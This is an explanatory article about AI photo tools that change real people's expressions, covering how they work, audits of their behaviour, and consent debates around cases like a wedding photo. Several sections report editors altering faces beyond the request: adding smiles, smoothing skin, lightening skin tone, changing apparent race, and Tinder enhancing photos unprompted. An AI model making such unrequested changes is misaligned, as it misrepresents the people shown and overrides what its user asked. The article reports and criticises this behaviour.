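# AI edits that change real people's expressions in everyday photos, and whether the people shown should agree

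## What an expression edit is and how it became an everyday tool

An expression edit changes the emotion or attention shown on a real person's face in a photograph. Examples include adding a smile or tears, opening closed eyes, and turning a gaze towards the camera. Skilled retouchers could do this by hand long before phones could. Since 2023, phone makers and app developers have released tools that let anyone do it by tapping a face or typing a sentence. The person whose face is changed usually has no part in the decision.

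Most photo edits don't change anyone's expression. Cropping removes part of the frame, and colour correction shifts brightness or tint. Skin retouching does change a face, sometimes a good deal, but a man who looks bored still looks bored after a pimple is removed. Product names can be misleading. Moods, a Google Photos feature, is a set of filters and doesn't edit expressions. It began reaching users worldwide in September 2026, according to *These Google Photos features are now available to even more users* (Gangwar, 2026).

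Some cases are borderline. Cropping out the toppling cake that everyone is laughing at can make the laughter look cruel. This may mislead just as badly as an expression edit, but it isn't one, because every face stays as the camera recorded it. Choosing a different photograph from the roll doesn't count either, since it changes no face. Removing someone's sunglasses does count, because the software has to supply eyes that the camera never recorded, open and looking in some direction. The definition also covers changes that nobody requested, such as when an editor wants a brighter picture and gets back a slightly different smile as well.

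Suppose Ana photographs a group at a wedding and uses software to make Ben, a guest who is not smiling, appear to smile. Ana is the editor, the human who asks for the edit, and Ben is the person shown. Ana may keep the picture on her phone, post it, or sell it for an advertisement. The image is the same each time, but its use affects how many people see the smile and what they take it to mean. In the advertisement, Ben appears to be pleased with a product. Most viewers will not know him, but he is still identifiable, meaning that at least some viewers can recognise him from his face or the context, as the other guests certainly will.

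The edit works the same way regardless of why Ben was not smiling. He may have been speaking when the photo was taken, he may dislike smiling for cameras, or one of his parents may have died that month.

### Four permissions

Ben can give Ana permission to take his picture, keep it, alter it and publish it. He could grant any one of these permissions and withhold another, though people treat them as one because they rarely come up at a wedding. He might let Ana edit a picture to open his eyes but never want it online. Or he might let her post the picture with his scowl but object to her altering it.

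Consent can be express or implied. Express consent is something Ben says or writes, such as "yes, put it online". Implied consent is what others may fairly infer from how he behaves in the circumstances. When Ben joins the row and faces the lens, he agrees to be photographed, and since people take wedding pictures to keep them, he also agrees to Ana keeping this one. He probably expects her to share it with the other guests, but it is less certain that he expects her to post it publicly. Posing clearly doesn't imply consent to appear in an advertisement, which is one reason commercial photographers ask the people they photograph to sign a release.

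Consent to alteration is harder to infer from conduct, because standing still for a camera is hardly evidence of it. Ben may expect Ana to straighten the horizon or take the red out of his eyes. Whether he expects her to change his mouth depends on what he knows about her phone. He may not mind if he sees the edit as tidying up, but he may if he sees it as someone else choosing his expression for him. Commercial releases often mention alteration explicitly, which suggests that the industry does not assume people agree to it when they agree to the other terms.

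### From borrowed faces to requested ones

Google released Best Take in October 2023 on its Pixel 8 and Pixel 8 Pro phones to address what its teams called the "group shot dilemma", the difficulty of catching everyone at a good moment at once. *How Best Take makes your group photos better* (Onyeukwu, 2024) explains how it works. The photographer takes several pictures within seconds of each other. AI models use the timestamps to find the pictures that belong together, detect head poses and facial expressions, and suggest faces that are smiling and turned to the lens. The software then blends these faces into one picture and repairs errors in the background. The photographer can accept the automatic version or choose a face for each person. TechRadar's *Google Pixel 8 Pro's Best Take feature will fix your group photos* describes a trial at the launch event, in which the writer sat with three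 models and pulled a different expression for each shot.

Trusted Reviews' *Google Pixel's AI photo revisions are making me uncomfortable* pointed out that Best Take needs a second photograph to take the expression from. It could therefore give Ben a smile only if he had really smiled within the same few seconds. The writer still objected on behalf of the person shown, because someone who was upset on a particular day might not want friends or family to change their expression for the sake of a nicer picture. Google's designers had some sense of this. Onyeukwu quoted Navin Sarma, a research product manager, saying that even subtle differences "can matter to each person in the photo". But whoever held the phone chose the expression, so Ben could influence the choice only if he was with Ana when she made it.

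Samsung has a close equivalent, Best Face, which takes its alternatives from a Motion photo, a still picture with a short video attached. Samsung's *Capture group shots with Motion photos on your Galaxy phone* tells users to tap "Choose best face" and select the expression they want. According to Samsung, the phone records 1.5 seconds on either side of the shutter press by default, and the tool handles up to five people, with three recommended faces. Best Face has the same limit as Google's version, with an even shorter window.

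With the Pixel 10, Google also tried to automate the choosing. Auto Best Take is meant to merge a burst of group shots into one good picture unprompted. Google's *Pixel Best Take Lets Everyone Look Their Best in Photos* recommends it to travellers who hand their phone to a passer-by. The same page suggests Best Take for weddings, where the bride may blink just as the groom smiles, and promises that "both will be beaming in the final image". In Android Authority's *I've had the Pixel 10 for 10 months, and I'm still confused* (2026), a reviewer who had taken more than 4,000 photos and videos with the phone could not reliably trigger the automatic version. A few times an extra picture appeared, with a head at an angle that matched neither of the originals, and the reviewer could not tell whether it was a merged picture or another frame. Ben, who sees only the finished picture, has even less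 evidence of whether it was merged.

By late 2025, changing an expression no longer required a second frame. Google had begun to offer instruction edits, which are generative edits (a model produces new image content instead of adjusting existing pixels) requested in ordinary language. In mid-October, *10 ways you can ask Google Photos to edit your photos* (Tran, 2025) suggested ten requests for eligible Android users in the United States. They involved subjects such as a window reflection, a fence, a field of sunflowers and a dog in a pumpkin costume, and none altered a person's expression. Four weeks later, *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos* (Marzan, 2025) opened with a request that let one user change three people's faces: "Remove Riley's sunglasses, open my eyes, make Engel smile and open her eyes." Marzan gave a friend's closed eyes and missed smile as examples of "a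 minor flaw", a description that is reasonable for a picture but stranger for the person in it.

These edits draw on face groups, the sets of pictures that a photo app has sorted together as showing the same person. At the launch, Android Authority noted that the user must have face groups working and the faces labelled, but needs no particular phone. The user also needs no skill. TechRadar's *Blinked in a photo?* gave "Make Sarah smile" as a complete instruction, with no masks or layers to learn. Unlike with Best Take, Ana can make Ben smile even if he scowled through the entire wedding, because pictures from a barbecue three summers ago can guide the model. This links two of the four permissions, since every picture that Ben let Ana keep can now help her alter the others.

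Chat assistants don't need a photo library either. During 2025, assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini became able to edit an uploaded photo from a typed request. Ana, or a stranger who found the picture online, would need only that one photo and the words "make him smile". Without other photos of Ben, the model can only approximate his smile.

### What phones and apps offer in December 2026

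Google offers the most face-editing features. Best Take is still current, and Engadget's *This Pixel Camera feature will make sure you look your best* (2026) recommended it to Pixel owners in December. The edits based on face groups have spread well beyond expensive phones. In January 2026, Google brought them to India in seven languages, on any Android device with at least 4GB of memory and Android 8.0 or later (Google, 2026). Its suggested uses included opening a friend's eyes and making a friend smile.

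Samsung's Best Face works on the Galaxy A56 and on Galaxy S phones from the S23 onwards once they run the One UI 7 software, according to Tom's Guide's *The Galaxy S25 has a feature to fix your group photos*. Samsung also has a general editor. Its *Photo Assist* explains that Galaxy S26 owners can type the change they want and that the phone saves the result as a copy marked as using generative AI. The examples involve objects, such as the pattern on a cup, and don't mention expressions. Phone galleries and chat assistants may be converging on the same models. Android Authority's *Samsung’s Recompose tool could let you shift a photo’s perspective with AI* (2026) reports that test software for Samsung phones contains a hidden setting that seems to refer to Google's Nano Banana image models, which Google Photos also uses, and that another tool in the software switches to a model labelled "GPT".

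Apple has been more reserved about faces, at least in the tools it promotes. In June 2026 it announced a revamped Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects, and two new AI tools for its Photos app, Extend and Reframe, which deal with framing (Mayo, 2026, *AI photo editing in iOS 27*). Nield (2026) describes all three in *3 useful ways AI can improve your photos in iOS 27* and presents none of them as a way to change an expression. Expression edits are still available on iPhones, because Google began bringing its instruction edits to the iPhone version of Google Photos in November 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has its own image model, Muse Image.

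It is hard to say how many people make expression edits. SamMobile (2026) reported that 74% of people do not use Photo Assist to improve their photos, but that figure covers every kind of edit and is of little use for estimating edits to faces. The Android Authority review of the Pixel 10 included a reader poll on Auto Best Take, which drew 296 votes. In it, 13% said their phone made such pictures all the time, 17% said they always picked the faces by hand, and 30% said they had no idea what the question was about. A self-selected poll of this size cannot measure use in the population. But if nearly a third of voters on a website for phone enthusiasts did not recognise the feature, it is hard to argue that a wedding guest gives implied consent to it by posing.

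There is clearly some demand for better expressions in photos, partly from the people shown. In a press release promoting its editing tools, Samsung reported that almost a third of Australians are frequently asked for a retake by a partner or friend who is unhappy with a facial expression, presumably their own. In a retake, however, the partner or friend controls the new expression.

Sexual and fraudulent fakes can come from the same kinds of model, but they are a different problem. Hardly anyone defends putting a real person's face into pornography without permission, or imitating a relative's face to get money, and people mostly argue about how to prevent and punish these fakes. With Ben's smile, people disagree about whether Ana has done anything wrong.

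Some people think Ana has done ordinary retouching, much like telling everyone to say cheese, and needs no one's permission. Others think she may do as she likes with a keepsake but must not alter a picture that she offers as a record of what happened. Others would let her make the edit and share it if she marks it, so that viewers know the smile came from an edit. Still others think she should ask Ben, because it is his face. A person can hold more than one of these views, and might well want Ana to ask Ben before she sells the picture, mark it if she posts it, and do as she likes with the copy on her phone.

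## How the software changes a face, and why it alters faces unasked

When software copies Ben's smile from another frame, nearly all of Ana's photograph stays as the camera recorded it. But a model that generates a smile usually remakes the entire picture, including the faces of people Ana never mentioned, even when it has other pictures of Ben to work from.

### Taking a face from another frame

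Suppose Best Take or Best Face has one frame of Ben scowling and another, perhaps a second later, of him smiling. The camera and his head have both moved slightly, so copying his face straight across would leave it too high, too large or at the wrong tilt. The software therefore has to align the frames first, usually by finding landmarks in both, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and then shifting, rotating and scaling one frame until its landmarks line up with the other's. It then cuts out the smiling face, lays it over the scowling one and blends the two frames gradually near the edge of the cutout so that no seam shows.

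Phone makers' versions may differ in detail. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) applies the same steps to a related task, pasting one region of an AI-edited face back onto the original photograph. Without alignment, the face gets double contours. In early tests on faces in profile, the outline landed in the wrong place and the software pasted a translucent "ghost nose" onto the cheek. The final version skips the pasting when a head is turned too far. A phone that merges group shots has a similar problem whenever someone looks away between frames.

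Apart from the blended edge and any repairs to the background, everything in the merged picture came from the camera. Ben's teeth are his own, but they come from a photo taken at a different moment from the rest of the picture.

### Generating the picture again

Most published instruction editors are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. When Ana types "make him smile", an encoder first compresses her photograph into a smaller grid of numbers. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, an openly released model from 2022, the encoder reduces the 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 pixel picture to 16,384 numbers. Each cell of the grid represents a square of 8 by 8 pixels.

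The software then has to loosen the photograph enough to change it. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Editing on the Generative Manifold*, describe a common strategy, which is to mix the encoded photograph with noise:

noisy version = √α × photograph + √(1 − α) × noise

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.64, the mixture contains 0.8 times the photograph and 0.6 times the noise, and much of Ben's closed mouth survives. If α is 0.04, the weights are 0.2 and about 0.98, and very little of his face remains. With too little noise, the model tends to rebuild the scowl. More noise lets it draw a smile, but also a slightly different nose. Other editors start from pure noise and give the model the encoded photograph as an input at every step.

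Ana's instruction, also converted into numbers, steers each step. The model makes one prediction without the instruction and one with it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = without instruction + s × (with instruction − without instruction)

Suppose one number in the prediction is 10 without the instruction and 12 with it. The software uses 12 if s is 1 and 20 if s is 5. A larger s makes the smile more likely to appear, but it also strengthens everything else the model associates with the request. Hu and colleagues note that stronger guidance can amplify the model's errors and spread changes beyond the intended area. After the last step, a decoder expands the finished grid into pixels.

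Some products don't use diffusion. OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. The consequence for Ben is the same, because neither process copies pixels from the photograph. If the bride's veil looks unchanged afterwards, the model has reproduced it well, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will reproduce the faces equally well.

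Tang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ExpressEdit*, made these small differences visible. They gave five commercial editors a picture of a character with the prompt "Make her smile" and compared each result with the original, pixel by pixel. All five editors altered pixels throughout the image, including the hair and clothes. The GPT version they tested shifted colours the most, and two versions of Google's Nano Banana 2 left a diagonal pattern. When Tang and colleagues made eight edits in a row with Nano Banana 2 Pro, the noise built up until it spoiled the picture. Their own Photoshop plugin, which edits only a region the user selects, changed nothing outside that region. The pictures were drawings, whose flat colours make noise easy to see. In a photograph, most people would probably miss it after a single edit.

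### Using other pictures of the same person

If Ben kept his mouth closed at the wedding, Ana's photograph doesn't show his teeth, so a model that opens his mouth in the picture has to invent them.

Other pictures of the person can fill the gap. In *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*, Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026) explain how one family of systems uses them. An encoder extracts visual features from one or more pictures of a person. A small network condenses these features into a fixed number of "identity tokens", each a list of numbers, which the image model uses as it turns noise into a picture. Garibi and colleagues show one token that responds mainly to the eyes, one to the nose and one to the lips, with the same pattern for two different people. Earlier systems had no such encoder and ran a separate optimisation for each person.

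Google Photos may work with tokens like these, or it may give the model a few pictures from Ben's face group. Either way, his old photographs improve the likeness but don't recover anything the camera recorded at the wedding. Garibi and colleagues found that their encoder doesn't fully separate a person's identity from the composition of the picture, so pose and layout can carry over. Expression might carry over as well. If every picture of Ben in Ana's library shows him laughing at parties, a request to change only his tie could make him look merrier. This is conjecture, but anyone with a labelled photo library could test it.

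Even with good references, an edited face tends to lose its resemblance to the real person. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that this "identity drift" was visible when editing methods changed an expression, and greater when they turned the head. The drift accumulated over successive edits because each edit started from the previous result. PHOTA, a system that keeps the person's identity available throughout, drifted much more slowly than most, but it still drifted. An editor who wants to try several versions of Ben's smile would therefore do better to start from the original photograph each time.

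### Keeping the edit inside a mask

The remedy for unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture is old and simple. The software lets the model regenerate everything, keeps the part that the editor wanted changed, and restores the rest from the original. For every pixel it calculates

output = M × edited + (1 − M) × original

where M, the mask, is 1 where the edit should apply, 0 where it should not, and something in between along the edge.

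Suppose Ana is also in the wedding picture, standing beside Ben while a waiter takes the photo with her phone. She asks the software to make Ben smile, and it puts his face inside the mask and hers outside. The table tracks the brightness of four pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Pixel | M | Original | Edited | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of Ben's mouth | 1 | 90 | 170 | 170 |
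| Ben's forehead | 1 | 140 | 152 | 152 |
| Ben's jaw, at the edge of the mask | 0.5 | 120 | 130 | 125 |
| Ana's cheek | 0 | 160 | 171 | 160 |

The model had lightened Ana's cheek by 11 points, and the mask restores it to exactly 160, though saving the file as a JPEG may shift the value by a point or two. Ben's forehead lies inside the mask, so it stays 12 points lighter, even though a smile doesn't require that change. A smaller mask around his mouth would protect the forehead. But a smile also lifts the cheeks and creases the skin around the eyes, so if the mask is too small, the mouth may smile while the rest of the face doesn't change to match.

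Some diffusion editors apply the mask earlier, at each step of noise removal, by replacing the area outside it with a copy of the original that has a matching amount of noise. This can help the new part fit its surroundings. But in a model that works on a compressed grid, the decoder still produces every pixel at the end, so Ana's cheek will match the original photograph exactly only if the editor pastes it back in afterward.

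Ilyosbekov measured how much difference the mask makes, using requests for cosmetic-surgery previews. The study used eight synthetic people, each with one version for a facelift-style edit of the jaw and neck and another for a nose operation. The software that scores resemblance failed on one of these sixteen faces, so the main comparison used fifteen. The requests went to five commercial editing configurations: Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.0 Pro, FLUX 3 and two tiers of GPT Image 2.6. Ilyosbekov could score 151 of the 162 attempted edits. In every request, Ilyosbekov told the model to keep the same person and natural skin texture, and to avoid things such as beauty filters, skin smoothing and wrinkle removal.

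The main measure was the share of colour change that fell in the requested region rather than in a protected zone covering the forehead, brows and eyes. A value of 1 means the protected zone did not change, and 0.5 means it changed as much as the requested region. The median was 0.682 with instructions alone and 0.989 with the mask. The mask reduced the median colour change in the protected zone from 3.14 to 0.04 on a standard colour-difference scale, while the change in the requested region fell only from 6.6 to 6.1. When Ilyosbekov asked Nano Banana 2.1 for the facelift without a mask, the median was 0.537, so the forehead and eyes changed almost as much as the jaw.

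The masked score is high because the software copies the protected zone from the original. The failure of explicit written instructions to leave the rest of the face alone is more informative. A high score can also be misleading, since FLUX 3 scored 1.000 on the facelift request without a mask by returning nearly the original photograph. The study was small, made one attempt per combination, and included no requests for a smile. Its faces were synthetic, and one of the editors under test had prepared them. It is still good evidence that written instructions are a weak control over what an editor does to the rest of a face.

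### How often editors change more than the request

In *AI Edited My Face Without Asking* (Marie Claire UK, July 2026), the journalist Mischa Anouk Smith describes posing for her partner with one arm out, as if holding a dog's lead. He uploaded the photo to an AI platform, which the article doesn't name, to add a dalmatian. The platform added the dog, but it also gave her higher cheekbones, smoother skin, tidier eyebrows and a "beaming smile" with straight white teeth. Her partner had not noticed the changes to her face. A later request to turn her into Cruella de Vil made the smile even tighter.

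The largest audit so far of how often editing software makes unrequested changes to faces is *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026). The researchers ran six editing models on 1,066 photographs of celebrities and evaluated about a million images. Each session had four instructions in a row, which concerned hair, hats, glasses and the direction of the head or gaze. They tracked eight features of each face, including hair colour, beard and glasses, and counted every change that the instruction had not called for. They found an average of 25 such changes per 100 instructions. A typical one was a new hair colour after a request for a new hairstyle.

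The models made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, than to women, and more to older faces than to young ones. Only one of the two photo collections had skin-tone labels, and it supplied 95 images of 16 dark-skinned men, so the finding about them is based on few people.

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in skin tone, race, gender and age. They used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands, and edited each with 20 prompts in three openly available editors. Half of the prompts put the person in an occupation, such as chief executive or cleaner, and half dealt with subjects such as disability, ageing or pregnancy. None included an instruction to change race, gender or skin tone. Across the editors, 62–71% of the 5,040 results had lighter skin than the original.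 Skin was lighter in 72–75% of results for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. Apparent race changed in 14% of the edits of Indian people and 1% of those of White people.

AI models did this scoring, so Seo and colleagues had 30 people check a sample. On a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher scores mean lighter skin, people's average scores for the three editors ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, while the AI averages for the same pictures ranged from 3.46 to 3.64. The human raters also saw a difference between racial groups, but they saw much less lightening overall. The direction of the result therefore looks sound, but the percentages may be too high.

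Neither audit shows how often an editor adds a smile that nobody asked for, which is the figure that matters most to someone in Ben's position. Nair and colleagues left expressions out because they are subtle and hard to score. Seo and colleagues chose portraits with neutral expressions, which would have been ideal for measuring this, but none of their five scores measured expression.

More is known about edits where someone does ask for a new expression. *PixelSmile* (2026) introduces a specialised expression editor and compares it with general ones. Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Edit, Seedream and LongCat kept the person recognisable but often made barely noticeable changes. GPT-Image changed the expression more clearly but also moderately changed the person's identity. FLUX-Klein did poorly on both counts. The comparison may be biased towards the paper's own editor, but Ilyosbekov saw the same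 trade-off on other requests, where the GPT Image tier that edited most strongly also preserved identity least.

### Why the changes tend towards smiles and smooth skin

The best-supported cause of unrequested changes is that the model regenerates the whole picture. Tang and colleagues found that this altered pixels throughout the image, but that no pixels changed outside the selected area when their plugin confined the edit to it. Ilyosbekov got much the same result using masks on faces in photographs.

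Loss in encoding probably adds to the problem. The compressed grid cannot hold every detail, and small faces lose the most. If each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, a 40-pixel-wide face at the back of a group spans only five cells, and the line of the mouth may fall within two or three. Developers routinely measure this loss by encoding a picture and decoding it again without any edit, but none of these studies measured how much of a changed expression it accounts for. The noise that Tang and colleagues recorded could come from encoding, generation, a hidden watermark or a mixture of these.

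The changes also tend in particular directions, which neither cause explains. Random errors would dull teeth about as often as they whitened them, and the journalist's dalmatian edit might have added a slight frown. The most common failure Ilyosbekov found was "generic beautification", with smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes. Seo and colleagues found a shift towards lighter skin. These patterns suggest that the models have learned what faces in pictures usually look like, or what people usually prefer, and use this to fill in any detail the request leaves open.

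A model could learn this in several ways. People smile for cameras and tend to post the pictures they look good in, so a large collection of internet photographs over-represents smiling, flattering ones. In the paired examples that teach a model to edit, the "after" pictures may look more polished than the "before" pictures. Developers also tune models on human ratings, and raters may reward an attractive face even when it is less faithful. Context could matter too, since someone walking a dalmatian in a photograph is probably smiling, and a model that adds the dog may also add a smile. Nair and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their hair results, that the models have learned accidental associations between features.

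All of this is inference from the models' outputs. Clare McGlynn, a law professor interviewed by Marie Claire UK, sees traditional views of women and beauty in the result. That is a reasonable reading, but she had no access to the system's training data. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would be to train two otherwise identical editors, one on mostly smiling faces and one on mostly neutral faces, and count the smiles each adds to pictures of dogs, ties and sunsets.

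The closest thing to an experiment is a trial by Seo and colleagues, who added a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone, nose and hair, to the instructions and ran one editor again. The editor then changed apparent race less often or less markedly for every non-White group, and about as much as before for White people. This fits the idea that the model falls back on a default when the prompt doesn't describe these features. The size of the improvement is harder to accept, because the reported reductions average about 0.87 points across the seven groups, while the editor's average score had been only 0.62 points above the bottom of the scale.

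If the description does help, Ana could write something similar, such as "keep everyone's expression exactly as it is". That is easy to add, but given the results of Ilyosbekov's detailed prohibitions, she should still compare the faces afterwards.

### Cases in which the cause is disputed or unknown

Outside a laboratory, it is often impossible to tell which tool changed a face, or whether a person approved the change. In January 2024, the Australian broadcaster Nine showed a picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament, with enlarged breasts and a bare midriff, although her dress covered her stomach in the original photograph. Nine apologised and blamed automation in Photoshop, which its graphics staff had used while resizing the image. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that the changes would have required human intervention and approval. These accounts could both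 be true, because tools that extend a picture beyond its edge have to invent what lies there, and a hurried employee can accept the result without looking closely. The edit changed Purcell's body and clothes, and if Nine's account is right, it was still unrequested.

Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes skin grow too quickly and blister. She found a photograph of herself in a workplace newsletter in which AI had smoothed her skin and removed redness and the hard skin on her hands. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reported in October that someone had used AI to rearrange the newsletter's images, reportedly without intending to change anyone's appearance. Morgan said that AI could "eradicate the hospital appointments and bullying I've been through" in seconds.

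Canva, a design company, said that its software does not automatically retouch photos and that it was looking into the case, but it had not confirmed a cause. An image model may have smoothed the skin by regenerating the whole picture in response to a request about layout, or someone may have applied a retouching filter and forgotten about it. The case differs from BBC Wales's tests, in which the broadcaster explicitly asked chatbots to make people with visible differences look "normal".

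In a related complaint in September 2026, a Stanford student alleged that AI edits to a promotional image for the university's dining service had changed his race and gender, according to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased'* (2026).

### Enhancement without an editor

In all of these cases a person started the edit, but in 2026 the dating app Tinder introduced a feature that automatically processes some users' profile photos. Tinder's help page *Photo Enhance* describes it as a way to make pictures clearer and better lit. The page says the tool isn't designed to apply cosmetic effects or change facial features or skin tone, and that users can compare the two versions and go back to the original.

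A writer for Star Observer, an Australian LGBTQ+ news outlet, woke up to a Tinder profile picture with waxy skin and a swollen eyelid, and found the AI enhancement already switched on (*Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos*). Jeni Rubin opened the app after a month away and found that her picture had been edited too. "Those are not my teeth," she told NewsNation, as quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues*. Some people reportedly deleted their profiles (*When AI Tries to Improve Us*), and Tinder paused the rollout. By August, *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon* (Foley, 2026) was reporting complaints about unwanted AI images on other platforms as well.

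The complaints about sharpening are what one would expect from a generative edit rather than an adjustment to existing pixels. A blurred mouth doesn't show the shape of each tooth, so software that sharpens it has to get that detail elsewhere, and a model trained on other people's faces will supply teeth that resemble theirs. Whether Photo Enhance works this way is not public, so this too is an inference from the results.

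Tinder says an automatic check confirms that the enhanced photo still looks like the user. If the check relies on face recognition, it could easily miss what Rubin noticed. Ilyosbekov scored resemblance with a recognition model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.6 is a rough threshold for the same person. Edits made without a mask still had a median score of 0.803, even though many had also smoothed the forehead and the skin around the eyes.

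## The view that it is ordinary retouching

People who see nothing unusual in Ana's edit are defending the change she asked for, a smile on a guest who would otherwise look glum in a nice picture. They don't have to defend waxy skin or a stranger's teeth. They point out that portrait photographers were making the same change in the nineteenth century.

### Smiles drawn in pencil

Retouchers of that period worked mostly on the glass negative, where light and dark are reversed. Adding graphite to the negative made a spot print lighter, and scratching the emulsion made it print darker, according to the Royal Danish Library's account of the portrait studio Laurberg and Gad. A skilled retoucher could change an expression with these two techniques. In their manual *The Art of Retouching* (third American edition, 1891), Burrows and Colton promised students that they would learn to turn a fixed stare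 into "an easy, natural smile".

Their remedy for a pout was to alter the furrow that runs from the nose to the corner of the mouth, which a pout pulls downward. The retoucher pencilled out its lower end and added a little light above where the line would end in a more pleasant face, so that it seemed to curve up in the print. Some of the crow's feet had to stay so that the eyes and cheeks matched the mouth. A modern editor who draws too small a mask around Ben's lips has the same problem, because his eyes and cheeks won't match his new mouth.

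Retouchers also routinely fixed closed eyes. Max Planck Research's *Double Take* (2021) reproduces a pair of pictures from Clara Weisman's 1903 retouching guide and notes that retouchers of the time drew open eyes over shut ones. A 1909 photography course had before-and-after examples of the same repair, and of removing a child from a picture, according to PetaPixel's *This Was ‘Instagram vs Reality’ in 1909* (2021). According to the course, better equipment created the demand for retouching. Early wet plates gave soft prints, and customers accepted an exact likeness. The sharper dry plates showed their skin in more detail, and customers asked for less of that detail.

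This evidence shows that expression edits predate AI. It is weaker evidence that people accepted them, since a manual shows what its authors taught but not how often anyone did it. The trade also had doubts. The editor of *The Modern Practice of Retouching Negatives* (1889) considered removing blemishes a legitimate function of retouching, but placed attempts to alter the expression in its "debatable sphere".

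The sitter was usually the customer. Burrows and Colton describe a woman whose photographer, Mr. Smith, used bad lighting that made the bridge of her nose look flat. She rejected the portrait and went to Mr. Brown, who posed her better. Ben is not Ana's customer, so he can't reject her picture and go to another guest instead.

In WBUR's January 2025 radio discussion *Does a picture prove anything anymore?*, Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated images, argued that darkroom manipulation took skill that few people had, and that removing this barrier is "fundamentally new". A defender can answer that a harmless act doesn't become harmful when more people can do it. That is right, but cost used to limit which faces were changed. A studio retouched portraits that someone had paid for, while Ana can edit the expression of every guest in her photo library on the train home.

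### A face from the same few seconds

The best practical argument for this view is that it is hard to get everyone in a group looking presentable in the same photograph. If each of ten guests looks presentable in 80% of frames, independently of the others, all ten will look presentable in only about 11% of frames (0.8¹⁰). With twenty guests, the figure is about 1%. Guests' expressions aren't really independent, since a joke makes everyone laugh and low sun makes everyone squint, but anyone who has photographed a large family will recognise the problem.

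Photographers have long dealt with blinking in group portraits by taking many frames and choosing one, or by combining them. DIYPhotography's *If you want to learn the original art of negative retouching* mentions swapping the heads of people who blink as something readers already associate with retouching. Auto Best Take likewise looks for a single good frame first, searching up to 150, and blends faces only if none works, according to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*.

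When Ana chooses which of several wedding photos to keep, she is already choosing Ben's expression, and hardly anyone thinks she needs his permission for that. If she may pick the photo in which he smiles, it is hard to see why she may not combine his face from that photo with the bride's face from the next one.

Google relied on this continuity when it defended Best Take in October 2023. Reviewers had called the feature "icky" and "creepy", and the BBC put the criticism to Isaac Reynolds, who led the team developing the phones' camera systems, in *Google Pixel’s face-altering photo tool sparks AI manipulation debate*. He denied that the tool faked anything, since it offered only smiles the person had really made. He called the result a "representation of a moment". His colleague Lillian Chen, a product manager for Google Photos, later told Onyeukwu that pictures taken in such quick succession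 show "essentially the same moment".

Frames taken seconds apart can still capture different moments. Suppose the photographer stumbles during the burst and Ben laughs, and two frames later the bride's mother starts to cry. A merged picture could show Ben laughing beside a woman in tears. His laugh was real, but the picture could wrongly suggest that he was laughing at her. A single frame, however unflattering, preserves who was reacting to what. This matters little in most posed group photos, because everyone is smiling at the camera. Ana was also there and would probably notice the mismatch.

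An AI-generated smile is a harder case. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, predicted it in The Washington Post's *Flawless or fake?* (2023), asking what would stop Google from using faces captured at any time, and then from offering synthetic ones on request. Two years later, Google Photos users could ask it to make a friend smile. TechRadar welcomed the new tool, saying it could turn a forced grimace into "a real smile". By the test Reynolds gave the BBC, the smile isn't real if Ben never smiled that day.

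Defenders can drop the argument that the expression came from another photo in the burst and instead compare the edit to pencil retouching, since the retoucher of 1891 also invented smiles. That position is consistent, but they can then no longer say that Ben really made the face, and whether the edit is acceptable is again open to debate.

Phone makers also disagree on the matter. Apple's tools can erase bystanders but don't alter the main subject's face, according to *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*. Jon McCormack, the camera chief of the title, said that a photograph is "of something that actually happened". Apple has a commercial interest in sounding different from Google, but it is also a large camera maker that accepts a good deal of editing and still excludes the subject's face.

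### Pictures as memories

Rafal Mantiuk, a professor at Cambridge who works on graphics and displays, told the BBC that "people don't want to capture reality". He said they want beautiful images, and that the whole processing pipeline in a phone exists to produce them. He added that the human brain, like the camera, fills in missing information.

Reynolds went further in Inverse's *“Beyond Physics.” How Google Pushes Phone Photography Past Its Limits*. "Your memories are your reality," he said, and a photo that didn't match your memory would seem unreal to you. On WBUR, he said he remembers the joy of a holiday morning but not the coffee mug on the windowsill, so he would edit out the mug. He also said a couple on honeymoon may have felt alone at a waterfall that was full of tourists.

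Much of this view is persuasive for family pictures. People don't look through a wedding album to check whether someone's mouth was closed at a particular moment. PetaPixel's *We Ask Google About the New Pixel 8 Pro* (2023) quotes Reynolds on parents struggling to get "at least one good family photo per year". If such parents edit one child's eyes open in the only usable frame, they probably lose nothing they wanted to keep.

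Mantiuk's remark, however, was about how phones process images in general. Someone who wants a cleaner night sky may not want a friend's face changed. The remark also describes what people who take pictures want, which may differ from what the people in them want. Memories can differ too. If Ana remembers a cheerful gathering and Ben remembers getting through the afternoon a month after his father's funeral, the picture can match only one of their memories. Reynolds himself observed on WBUR that two people can remember the same conversation very differently.

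People can also come to want something different from a picture. Meghna Chakrabarti, who presented the programme, imagined that the mug on the windowsill had belonged to an uncle who died a month later. A tired or unsmiling face could become precious in the same way, and Ana can't know which one will. This is a good reason to keep the original, which Google's and Samsung's tools generally allow, but a weaker reason not to make the edit.

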